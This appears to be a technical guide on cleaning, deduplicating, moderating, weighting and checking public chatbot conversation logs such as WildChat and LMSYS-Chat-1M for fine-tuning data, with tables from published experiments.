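| AdvBench | 11.8 | 7.2 | 7.9 |
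| BeaverTails | 35.3 | 28.0 | 30.1 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.2 | 35.7 | 35.3 |

One pass gave about 70% of the benefit on BeaverTails, 85% on AdvBench and all of it on XSTest, which suggests that the content of the corpus mattered more than the repetition. But the experiment used pretraining text and a one-billion-parameter model, and it only compared one pass with 2.3, whereas a script can send the same prompt thousands of times.

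### The case against heavy removal

Removing too many near-duplicates can make a model worse. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025), which describes a 211-billion-token pretraining collection, cites the team behind FineWeb-Edu, a large set of educational web pages. That team reported worse models after removing near-duplicates across its whole collection, and suspected that it had lost too much good text.

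Penedo and colleagues (2024) give a likely reason in *The FineWeb Datasets*, which covers the larger collection behind FineWeb-Edu. They worked with dozens of web snapshots, and a page that stays online for years appears in many of them. When they kept only one copy of each page, an old snapshot was left mostly with text that had not stayed online, including advertisements and badly formatted lists. Models trained on the text removed from that snapshot did better than models trained on what was left. They suspected that deduplication helps mainly by removing copies from very large groups of duplicates, and does harm when the groups are small.

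Nguyen and colleagues therefore removed exact repeats within each source but kept near-duplicates across sources, so two differently formatted versions of a Wikipedia article could both stay. They expected this to preserve a variety of styles. Their models did well compared with models trained on other open collections, but those collections differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether the lighter deduplication helped.

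These results apply only partly to prompts. On the web, many copies are weak evidence of quality, because people preserve and republish pages they value. In a chat log, however, the largest groups of copies come from scripts. A prompt that 500 people copied from a popular guide is closer to the web case. Counting the different IP addresses a prompt came from helps to identify such prompts, though less reliably in the later WildChat data.

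Prompts are also easier to replace than good web pages. A developer who needs 300,000 prompts can remove all 1.2 million templated conversations from WildChat-4.8M and still have nearly two million to choose from.

The warning from web text applies most directly to deduplication by meaning. Many people ask for help with a cover letter, each in their own words, and deduplication can remove most of these prompts while keeping random typing, which resembles nothing else. If 10% of a collection is junk without duplicates and a low similarity threshold removes half of the ordinary prompts, junk makes up 18% of what is left. Training then also includes fewer of the ways people phrase common requests, which are the requests the model will receive most often.

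### What each source adds to a mix

Lambert and colleagues measured how much each kind of data contributed by retraining the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model without it. The persona data in the table are prompts that a language model wrote from the points of view of many invented people.

| Test | Full mix | Without WildChat | Without safety data | Without persona data | Without maths data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
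| Average of 12 scores | 60.1 | 58.9 | 58.0 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| AlpacaEval (everyday requests) | 12.4 | 7.5 | 12.4 | 13.5 | 12.0 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 95.2 | 74.7 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 72.8 | 70.1 | 71.0 | 53.6 | 70.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 76.2 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 76.8 | 64.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 62.1 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 62.4 | 62.2 |

Without WildChat, ten of the twelve scores fell, most of them slightly. The AlpacaEval score fell by two-fifths, which is consistent with the large gain the Olmo 3 team saw on that test when they added WildChat. If a model has to handle everyday requests, real prompts are evidently hard to replace with mathematics, code and synthetic instructions.

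Removing WildChat probably did lower the average, but only slightly. Five runs on the full mix that differed only in their random seed scored between 59.8 and 60.1, and the table uses the best of them. The average without WildChat was about one point below the mean of the five. A drop of that size would be hard to detect in the 70-billion-parameter model, where three seeds gave averages from 70.0 to 72.6. Removing WildChat also made the training set about a tenth smaller, which may explain some of the drop.

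The safety score rose by 2.1 points when WildChat was removed. Some WildChat conversations may have taught the model to comply too readily, or the score may have risen because removing WildChat increased the share of safety data from 11.8% to 13.2% of the mix. Replacing WildChat with the same number of harmless prompts from another source would separate the two explanations.

Removing the safety data lowered the safety score by 18.4 points and the average of the other scores by 0.6. A developer can therefore adjust the amount of safety data and expect little change in the other scores.

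The team also deliberately changed the weights of its sources. It took only the WildChat conversations with GPT-4 and cut them from 241,307 to 100,000. It used 50,000 of the 22 million examples in OpenMathInstruct 2, a synthetic mathematics collection, so that the collection's size would not determine its share of the mix. It also repeated 24 prompts with handwritten answers ten times each. Repeating a few important examples is a reasonable way to give them more weight, as long as the developer chooses them.

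### Better prompts or better answers

A conversation log can help a model through its prompts or its answers, and the fine-tuning experiment by Zheng and colleagues doesn't fully separate the two effects. Fine-tuning on LMSYS conversations with proprietary models produced a slightly better model than fine-tuning on upvoted conversations with open models, but the two sets differed in prompts, answers and amount of text.

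On MT-Bench, where the model scored 3.95 before fine-tuning, training on the open models' conversations produced 92% of the gain from training on the proprietary models' conversations. On the knowledge test MMLU, it produced only about half the gain, raising the score from 42.4 to 45.0, compared with 47.7 for the proprietary models' conversations.

The comparison with Vicuna is better evidence about prompt quality, because Vicuna's ShareGPT training data also contained answers from a strong proprietary model. The LMSYS model scored nearly as well, and the researchers concluded that the two collections have prompts of similar quality.

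Kopiczko and colleagues better isolated the effect of answers by having a very small model and a larger one solve problems from the same mathematics collection, then training Olmo 3 7B on each set of solutions. The table gives the best average accuracy they reached with up to 32 training passes.

| Training updates | Answers from Qwen3 0.6B | Answers from Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 6,400 | 21.6% | 26.1% |
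| 25,600 | 20.8% | 35.5% |

More training helped only with the better answers. A developer whose collection has weak answers should therefore replace them before looking for more prompts. But checking only whether the final result is right may not be enough to choose the best answers. In another test, solutions with wrong results worked about as well as correct ones, possibly because they came from harder problems.

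### Selecting examples by quality

A developer can also score every example and keep the best, but this changes the mix of tasks. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) tried this approach on the Tülu 3 fine-tuning data and SmolTalk, a collection of about 1.1 million examples built for small chat models. They used Llama 3.3 70B to label each example by task and rate its prompt and answer.

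Tülu 3 and SmolTalk differed in their mix of tasks and in conversation length. In Tülu 3, mathematics made up 36% of the data, and 95% of conversations had a single turn. In SmolTalk, editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice together made up about 30%, and 70% of conversations had several turns.

The researchers first took about 100,000 examples from each collection and kept the 80,000 or so with the highest ratings. Requests for information made up 12% of this selection, compared with 25% of Tülu 3 and 20% of SmolTalk. A Llama model trained on the selection did worse at coding and at following precise instructions than models trained on either unfiltered sample.

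To correct this, they relaxed the quality thresholds and added about 3,000 examples from the categories that had shrunk. The Llama model's coding score rose from 48.8 to 51.2 and its school maths score from 66.6 to 69.5. Its score for following instructions fell slightly further, even though this was one of the skills they were trying to restore, while a smaller model gained 3.3 points on the same test. Because the results are so inconsistent, it's hard to say how much of the change came from the added examples and how much from chance.

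Applying the method to both full collections produced TuluTalk, which has 808,000 examples. The Llama model averaged 51.62 on 14 tests after training on TuluTalk, 51.38 on SmolTalk and 50.32 on Tülu 3. TuluTalk's lead over SmolTalk is only 0.24 points, though Djuhera and colleagues describe it as the best of the three. They also report identical GPQA and MuSR scores for every model, which looks like a copying error because the two tests are unrelated. A four-point mistake on one test would shift an average by more than TuluTalk's lead. TuluTalk is better seen as equal to SmolTalk with 27% fewer examples, which is still a useful reduction.

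Quality ratings need extra care with chat logs, because real users often write unclear prompts or leave out context. About a tenth of the prompts in both collections were rated poor, often for these reasons, and such prompts tended to have poor answers. If a prompt makes sense at all, writing a better answer, or one that asks for the missing detail, is more useful than deleting the prompt.

### How typical WildChat's users are

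WildChat contains real people's prompts, but its users are an unusual group. Hicke and Tomlinson compared them with about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, using a language model to label each conversation by subject and purpose. The table covers users who were active on ten days or fewer.

| Subject | WildChat | Bing Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 21.6% | 3.5% |
| Programming | 14.5% | 5.1% |
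| Computers and electronics | 2.9% | 9.5% |
| Home and car | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Travel | 0.6% | 3.2% |

They measured the overall difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two groups divide their conversations among subjects in the same proportions and grows as the proportions differ more. WildChat's divergence was 0.28 from the least active Copilot users and 0.19 from the most active. For the purposes of conversations, such as looking up a fact or generating text, the figures were 0.34 and 0.26. WildChat's users therefore resemble Copilot's heaviest users most closely, and a developer who trains on WildChat gets few of the household and travel questions that occasional users ask.

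Copilot is not a neutral standard either, because it was attached to a search engine and about half of its conversations were still information lookups at the end of the study. Hicke and Tomlinson also left the templates from before September 2024, including the Midjourney one, in their WildChat data, which could inflate some categories. Still, a few templates are unlikely to explain why travel is five times rarer.

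Matching two collections by subject doesn't make them interchangeable. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to recognise which of seven collections a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. For WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M alone, it was right 79% of the time, and 75% after the researchers matched the two collections by subject, task, length and type of follow-up.

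The same kind of classifier can help a developer select prompts for a purpose. The developer needs a sample of the prompts the model is likely to receive, perhaps from an existing product. A classifier learns to tell this sample from the large public pool and gives each public prompt a probability, s, of belonging to the sample. The developer then draws prompts from the pool with weights proportional to

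w = s / (1 − s)

A prompt with s = 0.8 has a weight of 4, and one with s = 0.2 has a weight of 0.25, so the first is 16 times as likely to be drawn.

Suh and Chang tested this on models that imitate users. For each of the seven collections, they chose training conversations from the other six, either at random or with these weights. With equal amounts of data, models trained on the weighted selection always predicted the target users' messages better. For three targets, they also beat models trained on twice as much randomly selected data. Whether the method produces better assistants is untested, but trying it takes little compute. Deduplication should come first, since a template that resembles the target sample would otherwise enter the mix thousands of times.

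### Setting caps and weights

Capping a template family is usually better than deleting it. Many templates ask for tasks a general assistant should handle, such as translating a recipe or extracting names from a financial text. Keeping a few examples of each preserves the task without letting it dominate. The table shows how different caps would affect the 774 families in WildChat-4.8M, each with at least 100 conversations.

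| Limit per family | Templated conversations kept | Share of the remaining collection |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | about 1,250,000 | 39% |
| 100 | 77,400 | 3.8% |
| 50 | 38,700 | 1.9% |
| 5 | 3,870 | 0.2% |
| Delete all | 0 | 0% |

None of the experiments described here compared such caps, so choosing one is a matter of judgement. The cap should depend on which part of the prompt changes. If only a film title changes, five examples are probably enough. If each prompt contains a different job advertisement or financial report, each example adds substantial new text, and 50 or 100 may be worthwhile. Deleting a family makes sense if it is useless for the intended model, or if the model is meant to imitate human users.

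Developers should apply the cap before any random sampling. If a developer limits each family to 100 and then draws 300,000 conversations, the mix will contain about 15 from each family. Developers can keep one copy of other exact duplicates, with perhaps a few extra for common greetings. The evidence from web text is another reason to set a high similarity threshold for paraphrases.

The weight of each source should depend on what the model is for. WildChat made up 11% of the fine-tuning examples in Tülu 3 and 14% in Olmo 3 Instruct, so a share in that range is a sensible start for a general assistant. A model for casual conversation could use more, and one for mathematics much less. Safety data should have its own fixed share, so that adding chat prompts doesn't dilute it. For a product aimed at occasional users, the developer should raise the weight of household, travel and shopping questions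 and reduce creative writing, which would otherwise make up about a fifth of the WildChat portion.

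## Ordering the steps and checking the result

The order in which a developer moderates, deduplicates and samples a collection affects the cost and the result. Any of these steps can also remove good prompts without the developer noticing, so the developer should count the prompts each step removes, read some of them, and test the finished collection before training on it.

### WildChat-4.8M from start to finish

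Suh and colleagues cleaned WildChat-4.8M to train a model that imitates users. WildChat's developers had already made the first two removals in the table. The last column has advice for developers training an assistant instead.

| Step | Conversations left | Removed by this step | When training an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with everything collected | 4,804,190 | | |
| Remove sexual content involving minors | 4,743,336 | 1% | Keep this step |
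| Remove conversations with any flagged message | 3,199,860 | 33% | Moderate first prompts instead, given access to the complete version |
| Remove exact copies | 2,869,082 | 10% | Keep this step |
| Remove conversations also in WildChat-1M | 2,110,103 | 26% | Skip |
| Remove languages other than English | 1,016,665 | 52% | Skip, unless the model is for English only |
| Remove first prompts with a very common seven-word sequence | 247,830 | 76% | Cap template families instead |

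About 5% of the conversations remained. The researchers had already trained one imitation model on WildChat-1M, the open version of the first release. They wanted a second model based on different conversations for testing, so they removed the 758,979 that appear in both releases. A developer training an assistant can use the later release without removing these shared conversations, but about 67,000 of WildChat-1M's 826,319 distinct conversations have no match in it, perhaps because WildChat's developers filtered or redacted them differently.

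The exact-copy step compared whole conversations, including the answers, so if two users sent the same prompt and got different answers, it kept both conversations. A developer who plans to write new answers should also compare the first prompts alone.

The rule against repeated wording caused the biggest proportional loss. The researchers dropped a conversation if its first message contained any seven-word sequence that occurred more than 100 times in the collection. This rule deletes whole families of templated prompts, and it is more likely to delete long prompts because they contain more sequences. A prompt of n words contains n − 6 seven-word sequences. If each had a 0.1% chance of being a common phrase, the rule would delete 1.4% of ordinary 20-word prompts and 39% of ordinary 500-word ones.

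The same rule removed 36% of conversations in the English part of WildChat-1M. Naous and colleagues, who identified templates by reading, removed only 20% of nearly the same conversations. Some of the roughly 79,000 additional conversations that the automatic rule removed probably came from templates too rare to notice by reading, but many must have been ordinary requests.

With a cap of five per template family and no language filter, between 1.6 and 1.95 million conversations would remain, at least six times as many as the researchers kept. The figure depends on how many exact copies belong to template families.

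Two smaller rules may also help. Gul and colleagues found many first messages that contained a pasted chat history or a set of example exchanges, and removed those with labels such as "User:" or "Assistant:". Such prompts are odd training data for a chatbot, although the rule also removes genuine questions about chatbot code. The template filter in *MemBubble* (2026), a study of how a chatbot's memory affects the variety of its answers, groups conversations by their first 200 characters and keeps the one with the most messages in each group, which suits developers who train on whole conversations. It ignores openings shorter than 60 characters, so it keeps greetings.

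### Reductions in other collections

Suh and Chang applied the same procedure to seven collections. They kept English conversations, then removed exact copies of the user's text, conversations that opened with a very common seven-word sequence, and texts found in more than one collection. The table covers five of the seven collections.

| Collection | English conversations | Left after removing repeats | Removed |
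|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 766,545 | 415,087 | 46% |
| WildChat-1M | 473,246 | 285,771 | 40% |
| WildChat-4.8M | 1,672,053 | 225,212 | 87% |
| ShareGPT | 54,352 | 50,790 | 7% |
| ShareChat | 79,453 | 75,254 | 5% |

LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat-1M lost similar proportions, which fits the fact that both came from free services without registration. WildChat-4.8M lost such a high proportion partly because the researchers excluded everything already in WildChat-1M.

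ShareGPT and ShareChat are cleaner, as you would expect of conversations that people chose to share, but the table exaggerates the difference. Every collection had the same cutoff of 100 occurrences, whatever its size. A phrase used in one of every 5,000 conversations would occur about 150 times in the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M and 11 times in ShareGPT, so the rule would delete it only from LMSYS-Chat-1M. A cutoff that grows with the size of the collection would make the comparison fairer.

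### Choosing the order

For a general assistant, this order works well:

1. Leave out mostly unsafe collections, and delete sexual content involving minors.
2. Remove exact copies, both within and between collections.
3. Group near-duplicates and template families, but don't delete any yet.
4. Moderate all ungrouped prompts and a few from each group.
5. Choose which grouped prompts to keep, and moderate any that step 4 skipped.
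6. Set the mix and draw the sample.
7. Remove prompts that match test questions.
8. Write new answers and check them.

Deduplicating before moderation saves classifier time. At the prices assumed earlier, moderating 3.2 million prompts of average length would cost about $1,500. Templates account for 39% of them, so capping template families first would save about $600. With a 5,000-token policy, capping would save about $1,700 per category. These sums are small enough that a developer with a cheap classifier could reasonably moderate everything.

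Keeping only one copy of each prompt before moderation discards evidence that could help catch unsafe requests. Suppose a group of near-duplicates contains five equally unsafe prompts and the classifier misses 15% of unsafe prompts. If the developer moderates only one of the five, the request has a 15% chance of getting through. If the developer moderates all five and the errors are independent, the chance that none is flagged is 0.15^5, or less than 0.01%. In practice, the benefit is smaller because a classifier tends to make the same mistake on similar texts.

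A flag on one prompt in a group is a reason to inspect the others, but not to delete them all. In a group of 20 harmless prompts, a classifier with a 5% false positive rate would flag at least one 64% of the time, again assuming independent errors. Inspection is especially important for templates with a long variable part. One job advertisement in a group may be a scam while the rest are genuine, so the developer should moderate every prompt that will stay in the mix.

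Deduplication also changes the share of prompts that are unsafe. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 prompts are unsafe. If the developer removes 40,000 copies of harmless prompts, the unsafe share rises from 10% to 17%. If the developer instead removes 8,000 copies of unsafe prompts, the share falls to 2.2%. A developer should publish the share before deduplication, which describes what the service received, and the share afterward, which describes what a model would train on.

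Counts for other steps depend on the order too. Suh and Chang's table lists 1,672,053 English conversations in WildChat-4.8M, while Suh and colleagues report 1,016,665, mainly because they counted after removing exact copies and the overlap with WildChat-1M.

### Overlap between collections

Conversation identifiers reveal overlap only between releases of the same dataset, so the developer has to compare texts to find overlap between unrelated collections. Suh and Chang used exact matching on simplified user messages and excluded any full text of at least five words that appeared in more than one collection. Without the minimum length, the rule would treat common short messages such as "hello" as copies from another collection. A developer training an assistant would keep one copy instead of excluding them all.

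Developers should be especially careful with collections assembled from others, such as ShareLM, which includes WildChat. The copied parts are easiest to remove by source, before comparing any text.

### Overlap with tests

If a model has trained on a test's questions, a high score may show only that it remembers them. Ai2 therefore checked the training data for its Tülu 3 models for overlap with its tests. It counted a training prompt as overlapping with a test prompt if more than half of the test prompt's tokens lay in eight-token sequences that also occurred in the training prompt.

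In a 20-token test question, a shared run of 11 tokens covers 55% of the question and counts as an overlap, but a run of eight covers only 40% and doesn't. The length of the training prompt doesn't matter, so the rule finds a test question pasted into a long document. It can't match a test question shorter than eight tokens.

The team removed 5.4% of WildChat's GPT-4 conversations, roughly 13,000, because they overlapped with safety tests. The share of test prompts that matched a training conversation was much higher for some tests. The table gives this share for jailbreaks from the "Do Anything Now" collection, another jailbreak test called JailbreakTrigger, and AlpacaEval.

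| Training collection | Do Anything Now | JailbreakTrigger | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, GPT-4 part | 54.0% | 9.0% | 5% or less |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 90.3% | 75.0% | 46.5% |
| ShareGPT | 5% or less | 5% or less | 19.2% |
| OpenAssistant 2 | 5% or less | 5% or less | 18.3% |

Many people paste popular jailbreaks they find online into chatbots, which probably explains the high figures for LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. A model trained on these datasets could score well on the tests by recognising the wording, but still comply with a new jailbreak.

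Tülu 3's AlpacaEval score fell by two-fifths when WildChat was left out of training. Leaked questions can explain little of that drop, because WildChat has little overlap with the test. A similar gain from LMSYS-Chat-1M would be much harder to trust.

The team also tried embeddings, but could not reliably tell a paraphrased test question from a different question on the same subject. Matching token sequences worked better and caught mathematics problems that differed from test questions only in their numbers, though it would miss a translated or thoroughly paraphrased question. Average scores fell slightly after several rounds of removal, either because leaked questions had inflated them or because the removed examples were useful.

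Safety data needs the same check. Lu and colleagues compared their safety training text with three tests of harmful requests. Of 1,000 BeaverTails test prompts, 196 overlapped with the training text's sources, 185 of them exactly. Those sources included BeaverTails itself and the related PKU-SafeRLHF. Only 2 of 520 AdvBench prompts and 3 of 200 unsafe XSTest prompts overlapped. Lu and colleagues therefore scored the models on only the remaining BeaverTails prompts, and the refusal rate still fell 5.2 percentage points less for the model trained on safety text than for the one trained on web text. Dropping the overlapping test prompts is a good solution when the model has already been trained.

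Some tests come from WildChat. WildBench has 1,024 conversations that its makers held out of the public data, according to Suh and colleagues, but a developer should check that later releases leave them out too. *Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) takes 1,136 test examples directly from the open version of WildChat-4.8M to measure whether a model can predict what change a user will request next. Anyone training on the full collection would have to remove those conversations before using the test.

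### Splitting by user

A developer also needs to hold back some prompts to test the model on. Choosing them at random can leave near-copies of test prompts in the training set, because one person often sends several versions of the same request. If a random 90% of conversations go into training, a held-out prompt with one near-copy has a 90% chance of having that copy in the training set. With two near-copies, the chance that at least one is there rises to 99%.

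Assigning all of a user's conversations to the same set prevents this. Naous and colleagues identified users by IP address and country, then put 90% of each country's users into training and divided the rest between two held-out sets. Splitting within each country keeps the mix of countries similar across the sets.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) warn in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* that an IP address is an unreliable way to identify a person. Several people sharing an address do not harm a split, since their conversations stay together. But a person or script with several addresses can end up on both sides of the split, so the developer should also keep near-duplicate groups together, even if their prompts come from different addresses. This works best after capping the templates, because a popular template could otherwise link thousands of users into one group.

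Kikuta instead kept one example per user, identified by address, and then split by date, with training data up to October 2024 and test data from January 2025 onwards. A date split measures how well a model handles newer requests, but prompts from a script that ran through the winter could appear in both sets. Keeping only one example per address would leave few such copies.

### Reading samples of what remains

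A classifier can't usefully check its own output, because the prompts it would flag are already gone. People should read a random sample of the finished collection. If a fraction p of the prompts is unsafe, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is

(1 − p)^n

If 1% of prompts are unsafe, a random sample of 300 has a 4.9% chance of containing none. If reviewers find no unsafe prompts in such a sample, the true unsafe share is therefore below about 1% with 95% confidence. For a sample of n prompts, the limit is roughly 3/n, so 3,000 clean prompts would support a limit of 0.1%. In a mix of 300,000 prompts, 1% is still 3,000 unsafe ones. The limit also assumes that reviewers catch every unsafe prompt in the sample, and it rises to 1.1% if they recognise only 90% of them.

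Requiring a perfect sample rejects many good collections. A larger sample with a small allowance does better, as the table shows.

| True unsafe share | Chance of passing with none in 300 | Chance of passing with at most 4 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | almost 100% |
| 0.3% | 41% | 82% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 44% |
| 1% | 5% | 3% |

The allowance shouldn't apply to the worst content. If a reader finds even one sexual prompt involving a minor, the developer should search the whole collection for similar ones.

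Each major language needs its own sample. If 12% of the prompts are in Russian, a random sample of 300 contains about 36 of them. Finding no unsafe prompts among those 36 would show only that the unsafe share in Russian is below about 8%. Finding none among 300 Russian prompts would lower that limit to 1%. The dataset's language labels also need checking. Zhang and colleagues had a language model confirm that conversations labelled English were entirely in English, which excluded translation tasks, among others.

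Readers will also notice faults that safety classifiers aren't designed to detect. Suh and Chang found placeholders for removed names in 28.2% of their LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations and privacy placeholders in 1.3% of those from WildChat-4.8M. *MemBubble* excludes conversations with such placeholders, but doing so would remove more than a quarter of LMSYS-Chat-1M. Replacing the placeholders with invented names would preserve the prompts.

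### Reading samples of what was removed

The removed prompts are worth checking as carefully as the kept ones, with a separate sample for each filter. Gul and colleagues removed every conversation that mentioned Natsuki, Sayori, Monika or Yuri, because one user had written a great deal about these video game characters. Monika and Yuri are also ordinary names, so the rule would delete a request for help with an email to a colleague called Yuri. Anyone who read a few dozen of the removed prompts would probably notice such mistakes.

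A sample of 200 removed prompts is enough to estimate how many ordinary requests a rule removes by mistake. If 20 of 200 prompts removed by the seven-word rule turn out to be ordinary requests, the estimate is 10%, with a margin of about four percentage points. The rule removed 768,835 conversations from WildChat-4.8M, so between about 45,000 and 110,000 of those would have been ordinary requests.

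### Training with and without a filter

A developer can read the removed examples to see what a filter takes out, but has to train models to find out whether removing them helps. The developer can train one small model on the filtered data, another on the unfiltered data, and a third on the unfiltered data minus as many randomly chosen examples as the filter removed. The third model shows how much of any change comes from having less data. Each version needs several training runs with different random seeds. The tests should cover everyday requests, harmful requests, and harmless requests that look harmful.

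Measuring refusals can take little compute. Lu and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if any of ten phrases, such as "I cannot", appeared in its first 300 characters. This method matched WildGuard's labels on 97% to 99% of answers.

The comparison should include preference training if the final model will have it. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the models trained on web text and those trained on safety text scored within about one point of each other on refusals, general ability and following instructions after supervised fine-tuning. The advantage of safety text appeared only during preference training, so a developer who stopped testing after fine-tuning would have missed it.

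However, results from a small or briefly trained model may not carry over to a larger or longer-trained one. Lu and colleagues started from a model trained on 49 billion tokens. When they repeated the comparison with a version trained on about 4 trillion, the advantage almost disappeared. A small experiment is useful for rejecting a bad filter, but the developer should repeat any close comparison on the model that will be released.

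### What to record

A good record lets someone else repeat the cleaning and lets the developer undo part of it. It should include:

- the exact version of each dataset, with its download date and licence
- the name and version of every classifier, its instructions, its thresholds and the raw scores
- the deduplication rules, including how the program simplified the text and how it chose which copy to keep
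- the number of prompts before and after each step, in order, with the unit and a breakdown by language
- the reason for each removal, and the original identifier and group of each prompt that stayed
- the tests checked for overlap and the matching rule
- the random seeds, and the results of every sample that people read.

Dataset names alone are too vague to identify the exact data. Several versions of ShareGPT circulate under the same name, so Suh and Chang specify the files they used. Their copy of ShareChat had 129,584 records, while the dataset's own paper counts 142,808 conversations. Deduplication should also keep the same conversation from each group every time it runs. When two conversations in a group have the same number of messages, *MemBubble* keeps the one whose identifier comes first alphabetically.

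Removal requests are the hardest part to handle later. *sharetrawl* publishes a hash of every web address that has appeared in any retained version of its dataset. When someone asks to have a conversation withdrawn, the maintainers can tell whether it was ever public, even if they have since withheld it. People who know a conversation's address can also check the list without downloading the dataset.

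A training team may have shortened a prompt, translated it or written several new answers to it, so each version should carry the original identifier. If the source conversation is later deleted, the team can then find every version and leave it out of the next training run. The team should also keep a list of deleted identifiers and check new downloads against it, since an older copy of the dataset could still contain the deleted conversations.
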